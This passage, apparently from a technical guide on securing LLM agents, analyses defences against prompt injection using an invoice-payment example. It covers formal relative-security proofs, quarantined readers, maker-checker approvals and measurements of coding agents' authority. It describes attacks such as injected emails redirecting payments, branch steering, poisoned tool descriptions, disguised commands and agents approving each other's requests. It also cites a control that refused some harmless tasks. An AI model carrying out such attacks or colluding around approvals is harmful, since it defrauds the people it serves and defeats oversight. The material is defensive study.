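Branches also limit what labels can guarantee about secrets. Costa and colleagues give FIDES a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which stops secret values from flowing directly into places where an attacker can see them. The attacker may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Ruling that out would require a stricter property, noninterference, under which nothing an attacker observes may depend on a secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading something private.

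Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, suggests a different standard, which compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime rules but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

A leak here means that an attacker can tell two possible secrets apart. Suppose two runs start with different secrets, the attacker sends the same content in both, and he then observes different behaviour. He has learned something about which secret the agent holds. If L(A) is the set of all pairs of secrets that agent A can reveal in this way, relative security requires, in simplified form:

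L(real agent) ⊆ L(reference agent)

Dongol's main example is an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker could get the calendar with an injected instruction, but also with an ordinary request. The reference agent therefore has the same leak, so the assistant is relatively secure against that attack. Even the uncompromised assistant would violate noninterference. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it is no longer relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send it.

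Dongol points out a weakness in this standard. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a four-digit code whether the guess was right. For any two codes, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent already counts as leaking the difference between every pair. A real agent that sends the attacker the whole code would then count as relatively secure, even though a single guess to the reference agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the code. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rejects this case. It requires the attacker's inputs to the reference agent to be chosen by a rule that is fixed without knowledge of the secret.

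### The fence theorem

Dongol uses this standard to prove when taking tools away makes an agent safe. A fence is a runtime rule that revokes certain tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem says that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

1. The fence covers every tool that an injected instruction could call.
2. Nothing that happens later gives those tools back.
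3. Each injected instruction makes a single call, not a series of steps.
4. The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They can't depend on a secret or on whether the runtime refused an earlier call.

The proof allows the injected call to include any data the agent holds. The call fails because the runtime has already revoked the tool, so the theorem doesn't depend on detecting hostile text. It also satisfies the stricter uniform version. The basic theorem covers runs that end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, Dongol adds the condition that the model can't follow injected instructions forever.

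The agent has to lose its sending tool before it first reads untrusted content. If it reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, an injected instruction can make it send the secret before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. An agent that needs its tools back for the next email must first start a fresh session that contains nothing from the previous one.

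The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next, so it may not cover a secret that affects how many messages the attacker receives. The attacker must not be able to see refusals, and showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server. The attacker must also be unable to add content to the sources that the agent trusts, which rules out trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

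A fence would make the original, undivided invoice assistant useless, because the assistant would lose the payment tool as soon as it opened the email with the account number. This isn't a failure under relative security, since the reference agent loses the tool too. Dongol notes that a runtime that refuses every call would pass the test, so developers have to measure task completion separately. The poor results of the ordinary agent with labels and policies give a rough idea of how much task completion would suffer, because those policies also removed many actions once the agent had read something untrusted.

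The company could keep the assistant's fence by changing the order of the work. The user has already given the supplier and the amount, so the assistant could pay the account on file first, then open the email to archive the invoice. This suits a routine payment that the user has already checked, but not one that depends on the email's contents.

### Three verdicts on the Dual LLM pattern

A split agent needs a separate analysis because its reader has no tools to revoke, so an injection can only make the reader give a wrong answer. Dongol examines three versions of this agent, which all read the user's private notes and an email from an attacker. In the versions with labels, the notes are labeled private and the email is labeled public. The reader's answer is labeled private if any of its inputs was.

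| Version | What the plan does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Asks the reader to write a reply from the notes and the email, then sends it to the attacker | Leaks, because the reader can quote the notes in the reply |
| Labels on values | Does the same, but the runtime refuses to send private values | Secure, whatever the reader does |
| Labels on values, with a branch | Asks the reader a question and sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer | Leaks, because the choice between 1 and 0 can reveal something about the notes |

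The secure version is much less useful because it refuses even the honest reply. The runtime labels every reply private because the reader has seen the notes, so the attacker never receives anything. The notes still leak if he can see the contents of refused messages, for instance in an error message or a public log. Revealing only which tool the runtime refused is harmless in this case.

The runtime could send an honest reply if the reader wrote it from the email alone, because the answer would then carry a public label.

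In the version with a branch, both possible messages are harmless constants with public labels, so each passes the runtime's check. The secret affects only which one the agent sends. Explicit secrecy, the guarantee behind FIDES, accepts this agent but rejects the calendar assistant. Relative security rejects this agent and accepts the calendar assistant. According to Dongol, CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this kind of leak by also labelling values with the conditions that control them, but he modelled only its normal mode.

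In the invoice program, the same approach would give the decision to pay the label of the reader's yes-or-no answer, so the payment would count as untrusted even if the amount and account were trusted. A strict integrity policy would then refuse every payment that depends on the reader's answer. A company could make an exception for yes-or-no answers and accept the risk of branch steering, or it could base the condition on its purchasing records instead.

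### What the proofs leave out

Dongol checked his results with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. AI models helped generate the proofs, but an error in the reasoning is unlikely to have survived that check. The greater risk is that a real agent differs from the one in the definitions, which exclude several things that matter to the invoice assistant:

- **Hijacking without a leak.** An attacker who gets the assistant to pay him has stolen money, but he may have learned no secret.
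- **A faulty planner.** The proofs take the plan as given. If the planner pays an invoice twice, the reference agent does too.
- **Poisoned tools.** The main results don't cover these. An appendix does analyse two reported attacks through tool descriptions, but it assumes that the plan was fixed before any model read the descriptions. Even then, revoking only the hostile supplier's own tools didn't stop its description from causing a leak through another supplier's tool.
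- **Tools that answer according to the request.** If an attacker ran the currency converter, he could see the amount and choose a false rate in response.
- **Several agents working together.** A purchasing agent that passes on requests from suppliers would need a separate analysis.
- **Probabilities and amounts.** The verdicts don't say how likely a leak is or how much information it contains.
- **Agents without a fixed plan.** If the model chooses each call as it goes, there is no plan for the reference agent to follow.

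Comparing payments as well as leaks would not expose the false account number either, because the reference agent would also copy it from the altered email and pay the attacker.

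## How maker-checker controls differ from quarantine

Accounts departments usually guard against false invoices by having one person prepare a payment and another approve it. A quarantined reader would copy the false account number from the altered email, but the approver can catch it if she compares it with a source other than that email.

### Two keys for one lock

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. In 1973 Roger Needham observed that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made this "separation of privilege" one of its eight design principles. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) recounts this history and defines separation of duty as a policy that makes two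 or more people responsible for completing a task.

"Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys to open one lock, which is different from privilege separation despite the similar name. Quarantine is closer to least privilege, another of the eight principles, under which each program gets only the powers its job requires.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military security with the security that companies need, which is mostly about preventing fraud and error. As Nash and Poland explain in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Clark and Wilson proposed two main mechanisms. The first lets users change records only through approved programs. The second, separation of duty, divides each operation into parts and gives each part to a different person. A computer can't check whether goods have reached the warehouse,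 so the company relies on several people, who each see a different part of the transaction, to keep its records accurate.

Clark and Wilson also suggested randomly choosing who carries out some operations. A clerk with one accomplice among ten supervisors would then have a one in ten chance of getting the accomplice as the approver, and a one in a thousand chance of this happening three times in a row.

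The rule is now part of standard security guidance. *Separation of Duties*, control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to identify the duties they need to separate and to set people's access accordingly. The aim is to limit the abuse of authorised privileges and make it harder to do harm without collusion. For example, staff who administer access controls shouldn't also administer the audit, since they could give themselves access and then hide the evidence. NIST also advises organisations to consider all their systems together, because limiting a clerk to entering invoices in the accounting program offers little protection if she can also log in to the bank's website.

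### A supplier's invoice in the accounts department

Nash and Poland describe how a purchasing department handles an invoice. Applied to the supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros, their three steps are:

1. A data entry clerk records the invoice, including the amount and the account number.
2. A purchasing officer verifies that the goods have arrived and that the price matches what the company agreed with the supplier.
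3. A supervisor authorises the payment.

The second payment requested in the altered email would probably fail at the second step, because no delivery matches it. The false account number could still get through, since the goods did arrive and the price is right, unless the officer also compares it with the number on file. If all three people take the number from the same email, they will all sign off on a payment to the attacker.

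The file also needs protection from the people who use it. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a supervisor who creates an account in the company's books and so should not approve cheques charged to it. By the same reasoning, whoever changes a supplier's bank details shouldn't approve the next payment to that supplier. An invoice assistant that can do both has the combination of powers Sandhu wanted to prevent.

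### Fixed roles or a record of who did what

The simplest way to enforce separation is to assign each person one role permanently. Simon and Zurko call this static separation of duty and consider it impractical, because real organisations don't work that way. They list several looser forms, which a company could apply to its invoices as follows.

| Form | Rule | What a purchasing officer may do |
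|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may ever hold two conflicting roles | Verify invoices, but never enter one |
| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not use them at the same time | Enter an invoice as a clerk, then switch roles and verify it |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same item | Enter one invoice and verify a different one |
| Operational | One person's roles may not cover every step of a task | Enter and verify any invoice, but never authorise a payment |
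| History-based | Nobody may perform every step of a task on the same item | Enter and verify an invoice that someone else authorises |

The simple dynamic form offers little protection here, because an officer can get around it by switching roles. Nash and Poland prefer the object-based form. In the companies they observed, an officer with time to spare would help enter a backlog of invoices but would never verify one he had entered himself.

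Nash and Poland point out that if overly strict rules stop the only authorised person in the office over lunch from finishing urgent work, people will break them, for instance by borrowing a colleague's password. The system would then wrongly record that two people had been involved. They propose letting a colleague redo and take responsibility for an earlier step, so that the first person can perform the later one.

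The looser forms require the system to remember who has done what. Sandhu had proposed a way to do this in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988). Each item carries a short list of steps and the role that may perform each one. His later paper gives this example for a payment by cheque:

```text
prepare: clerk
approve: supervisor
issue:   clerk
```

When someone completes a step, the system replaces the role for that step with the person's name. Suppose a clerk called Tom prepares a payment and a supervisor called Dick approves it. The list now contains "Tom", "Dick" and "clerk". If Tom tries to issue the cheque, the system refuses because his name is already there, but another clerk, Harry, can issue it. Tom can still issue cheques for payments that other people prepared.

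The labels in systems such as FIDES can't enforce this rule by themselves, because they don't record who prepared the payment. Nash and Poland made a similar objection to an earlier proposal that labelled transactions with the roles allowed to perform them. If officers may both enter and verify invoices, such a label can't stop one officer from doing both to the same invoice. A runtime that enforces both controls therefore needs the history of each payment as well as the labels on its values.

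### Quarantine and maker-checker compared

The table compares the two controls for the invoice assistant. In the maker-checker version, the assistant prepares payments and a clerk releases them.

| | Quarantine | Maker-checker |
|---|---|---|
| What it separates | Reading outside content from choosing actions | Preparing an action from approving it |
| Who has to be honest | The planner, which means that everything it reads must be trustworthy | At least one of the two parties |
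| What it stops in the altered email | The request for a second payment | Both changes, if the clerk checks them against the company's own records |
| What gets past it | False values, and bad plans from a planner that someone has steered by another route | Collusion, and anything the clerk fails to notice |
| Main cost | Tasks the agent can no longer complete | Staff time and delays |
| What one corrupted party can do | A corrupted reader can return false answers. A corrupted planner can make any payment the runtime's policies allow | A corrupted assistant can only propose payments. A corrupted clerk can release a bad one but can't prepare it |

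Unlike quarantine, maker-checker can work even if nobody trusts the party that proposes the payment. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a handheld device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk could type in the details without giving a name or password. The device then required approval from two officers from separate teams, who could read the details on its screen and were responsible for their accuracy.

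An agent can take the clerk's place. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assumes that the adversary is the agent itself or an attacker who controls it. The agent drafts each action, a program outside the model decides whether to allow it, another program carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. The adversary can propose any action but can't change the deciding program, its rules or the records. Maker-checker doesn't rely on the planner, but like quarantine, it relies on ordinary software being sound.

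Jing tested the design on 313 cases, most of them computer commands such as deleting protected files. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% when the agent acted directly to 7.7% with every protection in place. Separation of duties accounts for only part of that drop, because the rate was still 30.8% before Jing added an operating-system sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, which shows that this kind of control can block legitimate work. These figures don't predict how well a clerk would catch false invoices.

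Quarantine mainly hinders unusual requests that the planner can't handle without reading the email, while an approval takes time even when the payment is routine. If a clerk spends three minutes checking each of 50 invoices a week, the company pays for two and a half hours of her time. It could require approval only for payments to new accounts, but then nobody would check the other payments.

Maker-checker controls also lose part of their traditional benefit when the maker is a model. Simon and Zurko explain that separation of duty discourages fraud by forcing a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, which makes exposure more likely. A model has no job to lose, and the attacker behind the email may be abroad and can try again next week if the clerk rejects the first payment. The second approval can still stop a bad payment, but it does much less to deter attempts.

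### The reader approves nothing

In a split agent, the planner and the reader both contribute to a payment, a little like a maker and a checker, but the reader never approves anything. It answers a question about an email, usually without seeing the planned payment, and has no authority to refuse it. It can make the payment fail by returning something that isn't an account number, but any invalid input could do the same.

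The planner also controls whether the reader is called at all. If an attacker has steered the planner through a hostile tool description, the planner can write the attacker's account number directly into the payment call without calling the reader. The runtime will then make the payment unless a policy stops it.

Requiring the reader to confirm every invoice wouldn't make it a useful checker. Each payment would formally need two parties, but the email's author could still influence the reader's answer through branch steering.

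But quarantine can protect a checker, which is why Chrome keeps web pages away from its User Alignment Critic. The invoice assistant could also combine the two controls by having a quarantined planner prepare each payment and a clerk release it. An email would then be less likely to cause a bad plan, and the clerk might still catch one with another cause.

### Counting the parties that an action needs

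The number of models in a system is a poor guide to how many of them must cooperate to move money. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method starts with a list of outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or crediting a payment to an account. For each outcome, it identifies which groups of principals could bring it about. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as an entity to which a system grants authorisations. A principal can be a person or a model.

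A group is sufficient if its members can produce the outcome without help from any other principal. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. Take the outcome "the assistant's system pays 4,800 euros to a new account", and assume that the runtime has no policy about new accounts. Chen and colleagues didn't test a split agent, but their definitions give these results for different versions of the invoice assistant:

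| Version | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
|---|---|
| Assistant without a payment tool | None |
| Undivided assistant | {assistant} |
| Planner and quarantined reader | {planner} |
| Undivided assistant, with a clerk who releases payments | {assistant, clerk} |
| Planner and quarantined reader, with either of two clerks releasing payments | {planner, first clerk} and {planner, second clerk} |

Quarantine leaves the number of required parties at one, because the planner can make the payment without the reader. Quarantine does make the planner harder to manipulate, but this method doesn't measure that. Adding the clerk raises the number to two but doesn't keep hostile text away from the assistant. A runtime policy that refused all payments to new accounts would make the outcome impossible, and one that asked the user to approve them would make the user a required party.

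Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from these coalitions. Let X be the full list of outcomes and X_C the outcomes that are possible under configuration C, meaning a particular choice of settings. System Authority is the share of outcomes that are possible:

v = |X_C| / |X|

For each possible outcome x, let m(x) be the size of its smallest coalition. Authority Separation is the average of these sizes:

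m̄ = Σ m(x) / |X_C|, summed over the outcomes in X_C

m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition, even if that coalition is available only some of the time. If an accounting system normally requires two people to make a payment but lets a supervisor make it alone during lunch, m(x) is 1 for that payment.

Principal Authority measures how much one principal can do. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x that includes principal p. Then

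a(p) = (1 / |X|) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over all outcomes in X

A principal gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other party and 1/3 if it needs two. It gets 0 if it can't make a necessary contribution to the outcome.

### Results for three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source program OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They used the same list of 599 outcomes for every configuration, and worked out the coalitions by inspecting source code and running controlled experiments.

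In Codex's Ask mode, which requests the user's approval for some actions, 597 of the outcomes are possible. The assistant can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279. The average number of required parties is therefore

m̄ = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467

The assistant's own score is

a(assistant) = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

In Full Access mode, Codex can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so both figures are 1.000. The mode adds only two outcomes, far fewer than its name suggests. Its main effect is that 279 outcomes no longer need a second party.

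| Configuration | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Average parties required | Main assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
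| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the ordinary file-editing tool but allows the same outcomes as Build mode, and a single party can still cause each one. The assistant can edit files from the command line or delegate the work to another agent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes command-line access, leaving only 76 possible outcomes. The invoice assistant could have OpenCode's problem if its developer removed the payment tool but left it a browser logged in to the bank.

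In Gemini CLI's Default mode, 473 of the 552 possible outcomes need the user's confirmation. Model Review adds an LLM that must also approve actions. This LLM is a required party for all but the 11 outcomes that finish before the review, so the average number of required parties per outcome rises by 541/552, or 0.980, to 2.837. The number of possible outcomes doesn't change.

### Copying authority and dividing it

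Adding an agent can either duplicate authority or divide it. If the company buys a second invoice assistant for busy weeks and gives it the same payment tool, either assistant can pay alone. Chen and colleagues call this replication. If one assistant can only prepare payments and the other can only release them, the company has divided the authority, because a payment needs both.

Two assistants that can each pay alone both have an individual score of 1 for the payment, but if each needs the other, both score 1/2. The assistant's score also falls by about half across many outcomes in Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user for confirmation. Adding the reviewer lowers it from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scores 0.450.

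Many of the helper agents in these products can do as much as the main agent. Each helper that Codex starts has the same score as its main agent. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, but it can bring about all 537 possible outcomes alone. Gemini CLI's helpers vary more. In the modes with command-line access, Generalist matches the main agent, while Investigator can bring about only outcomes that involve reading and scores 0.115 without Model Review.

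An attacker has more targets when several agents can each make a payment alone. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of following a hostile instruction. If any of five agents can make the payment, the chance that at least one follows the instruction is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). If the payment needs two agents, the chance that both follow it is 0.01%. Real agents' failures aren't independent, especially if the agents run on the same model or read the same email, so the actual chance that both fail is much higher than 0.01%.

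One agent can also be a checker for some outcomes and a copy for others. In Codex's Auto mode, an LLM reviewer called Guardian replaces the user as the second party for the 279 outcomes that need approval. Guardian scores 0.457, nearly twice the user's 0.233 in Ask mode. The higher score doesn't mean that Guardian is a better check. It comes from 134 other outcomes that Guardian can bring about by itself:

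(279/2 + 134) / 599 = 0.457

A company that has one agent prepare payments and another release them also has to prevent either agent from controlling the other. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, a person can't approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other". If the preparing agent can write the releasing agent's instructions, the second approval adds little protection.

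The same concern applies to the people who maintain the agents. In 1990, Sandhu proposed that when programs take over decisions from employees, separate programs should prepare, approve and issue a payment, and no one programmer should be able to modify all three. Others had argued that a single program could do all three steps, as long as its programmer didn't also operate it. For the invoice assistant, Sandhu's proposal would mean that the developer who writes the planner's instructions can't also change the program that approves payments.

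### A count of parties doesn't measure their judgement

AuthorityLens counts a reviewer as a full party whether or not the reviewer pays attention. A clerk who approves everything without looking counts the same as one who phones the supplier about a new account number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a report by Anthropic that people accept most permission prompts. They also count a reviewing model without checking whether it would make the same mistakes as the assistant. Gemini CLI's figure of 2.837 therefore means that an average outcome requires nearly three parties to take part, but it doesn't show that each of them makes an independent judgement.

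The average also weights all outcomes equally, so it can hide the one that matters most. If Codex's Ask mode stopped requiring the user's approval for one of the 279 outcomes, its average would fall only from 1.467 to 1.466. The missing approval would hardly matter for a temporary file, but it would matter a great deal for a payment to a new account. A company should therefore look at the smallest coalition for that payment rather than the average.

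Even that number may be too high. Chen and colleagues demonstrate a route to each outcome they report, but they may have missed another route that needs fewer parties. The number of parties they report for each outcome is therefore a maximum, and the number of possible outcomes they report is a minimum.

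## Building an approval step the planner cannot satisfy alone

A payment that formally needs a clerk's approval may still be under the planner's control. The planner might write the summary that the clerk reads, change the account number after she has approved it, or use one approval for two payments. To prevent this, programs outside the models have to handle everything between the request and the payment:

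1. The planner submits a request with fixed fields, such as the supplier, order number, account and amount.
2. A program compares the request with the company's policies, then allows it, refuses it or asks a clerk.
3. If the clerk approves, the program issues an approval for that exact payment.
4. The approval works only once.
5. Just before paying, the payment program compares the approval with the payment it is about to make.
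6. Every program records what it did in a log that the planner can't edit.

If an attacker has steered the invoice assistant's planner, each missing step gives him a way around the clerk.

| Missing step | What the planner could then do |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Word the request so that a clerk or a rule misreads it |
| Decision outside the model | Approve its own payment |
| Approval of the exact payment | Get approval for the supplier's account and pay another |
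| Single use | Repeat an approved payment |
| Check before paying | Replace the account number after the clerk has seen it |
| Protected log | Erase the record that it has already used an approval |

The planner must also have no other way to pay, such as a browser logged in to the bank, or it could skip all six steps.

### A request with fixed fields

*Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, lists what a request should contain: whom the agent acts for, the target system, the operation, the object affected, the arguments, how far the effects could spread, and the relevant circumstances. It leaves out the agent's prompts and reasoning because they are unstable and carry no authority. For the invoice assistant, this also stops a manipulated planner from adding a persuasive explanation of why the supplier has changed banks.

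Requests with the same effect should have the same form when a program compares them. If one program writes the amount as "4,800" and another as "4800.00", an exact comparison will reject a payment that the clerk approved. Rules that search free text for forbidden wording are more dangerous because they can miss a harmful action that the agent words differently.

In a split assistant, the planner's payment call contains the name VAR2 in place of the account number. The runtime must fill in the number before asking the clerk to approve the payment, because an approval of "VAR2" would cover whatever VAR2 held when the payment went through.

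### A decision outside the model

A simpler approach would be to tell the model to ask before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three current models and had each judge 150 cases five times. The cases included 59 dangerous commands written to get past rules and 30 harmless tasks.

| Model | Disguised dangerous commands permitted | Harmless tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
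| Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 0.0% |

These rates overstate how permissive the models were, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, and a clerk could have refused those requests. The models' inconsistency is a clearer weakness. Repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

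Security specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, draw the same conclusion in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend refusing every tool call that no rule allows, and sending high-impact actions to a person no matter how confident the system is. Jing's program also treats silence as a refusal, so a request that arrives while the clerk is at lunch fails.

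The program should also refuse to act when part of it breaks. Jing damaged his system in 32 test cases, for instance by removing the policy file or making the log unwritable. The system refused to act in 87.5% of them. In the rest, a fault could have disabled the control without anyone noticing.

### Approving a tool or an exact action

Dongol uses two examples to show why an approval should cover the exact action. Alice's agent reads an email and sends a reply after she approves it. The agent's memory also holds private data that its plan never involves sending.

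In the first example, Alice's approval lets the agent send one message, whatever the message contains. An attacker's email contains an instruction to send the private data. If the model follows this instruction after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it, the private data goes out under her approval. The runtime then blocks Alice's reply because her approval covered only one message.

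In the second example, Alice approves the exact text of her reply. The runtime now blocks the injected message unless the private data is identical to the reply. The attacker receives one copy of the reply in either case, so he learns nothing from the contents or order of the messages. But if the two texts are identical, the injected message goes out one step earlier than the planned reply would have, so an attacker who can time the messages learns whether the private data matches the reply.

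Relative security compares the agent with one that never obeys untrusted text. By that standard, the second agent is secure only against an attacker who can't see timing. An attacker who can see it learns one yes-or-no answer per approval. That would hardly matter for a long document, but it could confirm a guess at a short code if the attacker could get Alice to approve a reply containing the guess. Sending approved messages only at fixed times should hide the difference in timing.

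Timing matters less for the invoice assistant, where the main risk is theft. If the clerk's approval covers any one payment, a manipulated planner can use it to pay the attacker, and the runtime will then block the payment to the supplier. If the approval covers only 4,800 euros to a particular account, the planner can at most make that payment too early.

### Single use and the second check

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, includes permits that each allow one exact call. Its central theorem about permits is that every protected call uses up a permit that was issued earlier in the same task and matches the call's operation and arguments. The permit stays used even if the tool fails. This is safer for payments, because the money may already have left when a connection to the bank times out. The clerk can check with the bank before she approves another attempt.

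An approval can also become outdated. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to the current state of the records as well as to the action. If someone changes the supplier's bank details after the clerk approves a payment, the approval becomes invalid. EffectMatch also marks an approval as used before the first step that has any effect, so if two copies of a program present the same approval at once, only one can proceed.

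Making approvals single-use doesn't stop the planner from asking for another one. A clerk who has forgotten Monday's payment may approve the same invoice again on Thursday. Agenra therefore uses one check for permits and another to limit how many messages an agent may send. For the invoice assistant, the runtime rule against paying the same invoice twice blocks the second payment.

These details are easy to get wrong, as two versions of Jing's own system show. One version recorded which request a person had approved but not the contents of the file that the request would run, so an agent could get one file approved and then replace it with another. In two of seven tests of this attack, the replacement deleted a decoy file. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. After Jing fixed both defects, none of the seven replacements ran and the system blocked every attempt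 at reuse.

He found these defects and two others by running the tests; reviewing the design had revealed none of them. The reusable approval had looked like a passing case in the results until he tried to use an approval twice. A company testing its invoice assistant should also try to use a real approval twice, in a test account, and check the balance afterwards.

The log needs the same testing because the system checks it to see whether an approval has been used. Jing's log lost 9.66% of the records when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. A used approval could become valid again if its record is missing or if an old copy of the log is restored after a crash. Making the processes take turns eliminated the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

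### What each protection contributed

Jing's full set of 313 cases contains 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with an action or its approval afterwards, and 32 deliberate faults. He ran eight versions of the system, from an agent with no controls to one with every protection, and the table shows five of them. The second column covers only 117 of the disguised commands because the other five could not have run anyway.

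| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Tampering after approval blocked | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | Not given | 0.0% |
| Rules that check the command's text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0.0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Full architecture with a second check of the file | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

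The early versions differ in several ways at once, so only the effects of the last two additions can be measured separately. Checking the file again just before execution stopped nine more of the 31 tampering attempts. It made no difference to disguised commands, which don't involve changing anything after approval. The sandbox reduced successful disguised attacks from 36 to nine by limiting what permitted commands could reach. For payments, the closest equivalent is a limit at the bank, which would still apply if every control inside the company failed.

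The sandbox also caused all the refusals. Six of the 54 harmless tasks failed because the sandbox blocked work in locations that the deciding program had allowed. Making the two lists of locations match should recover some of these tasks.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the dangerous commands against the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The rates match partly by luck, because the simulation had predicted five harmful outcomes and none of them was among the five that occurred. Switching the sandbox off gave better evidence that it works, because 45 of 88 commands that it had previously stopped then got through.

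The study has other limits. Jing, an independent researcher, designed both the system and its benchmark, and he ran every test on one Windows computer. He has submitted the paper to a journal, but it has not yet passed peer review. He also didn't test agents that cooperate to get around the controls. His figures are more useful for comparing protections within his system than for predicting how often an attack would succeed elsewhere.

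### L3M: a reader, a writer, an approver and a runner

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon system that combines quarantine with separation of duties. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of many of its individual checks.

The clearest case of separation of duties in L3M is a file of commands for building software. An agent may edit the file but can't approve it. A person reads and approves it, and L3M stores a fingerprint of the file and the scripts it calls. L3M runs the file only while the fingerprint matches, so any later edit cancels the approval. The agent also can't add arguments when the file runs. An accounts department could do the same with a weekly payment file. The assistant would write the file, a clerk would approve its exact contents, and a separate program would send it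 to the bank unchanged.

The quarantined reader works much like the one in the Dual LLM pattern. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A small program gives a report's web page to a second agent, which has no project files or network access, and asks it one question. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the planner. It converts every failure or timeout into "unclear", so errors can't become an extra channel. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, provided its timing doesn't reveal anything more.

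This reader is optional in L3M. An agent that also opens the page itself will still read any planted instruction, and L3M then only limits what the agent can do. Eisenach and colleagues claim to have proved only that particular checks work as specified, not that a whole session is safe.

For actions that nobody can undo or limit in advance, L3M adds a reviewing model that has no tools. The reviewer judges the action safe or unsafe and may suggest a less risky alternative. The agent can accept the alternative, give up or defend its plan. L3M asks a person only if the two models still disagree after another round, and it refuses the action by default if nobody is present.

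Eisenach and colleagues measured the overhead of review on 37 command-line tasks. Of the reviewed calls, 2.4% ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew its request in another 2%. Review increased model calls per attempt by roughly 85% but didn't noticeably change how many tasks the agent completed. The tasks involved no attackers, so the study didn't measure how often a reviewer would catch a manipulated agent.

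This arrangement saves people time, but it is too permissive for a payment to a new account. One model can propose an irreversible action and another can approve it without a person seeing it, and both may be the same model if the operator hasn't configured a smaller one as the reviewer. The reviewer also receives the agent's stated reason, which a manipulated agent could use to mislead the reviewer. A company could keep the model review for routine requests and send every payment to an unfamiliar account to a clerk.

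### What the clerk needs to see

An approval request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoices into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Only someone who knows what went into the report can tell that sending it would violate the user's instruction.

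Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
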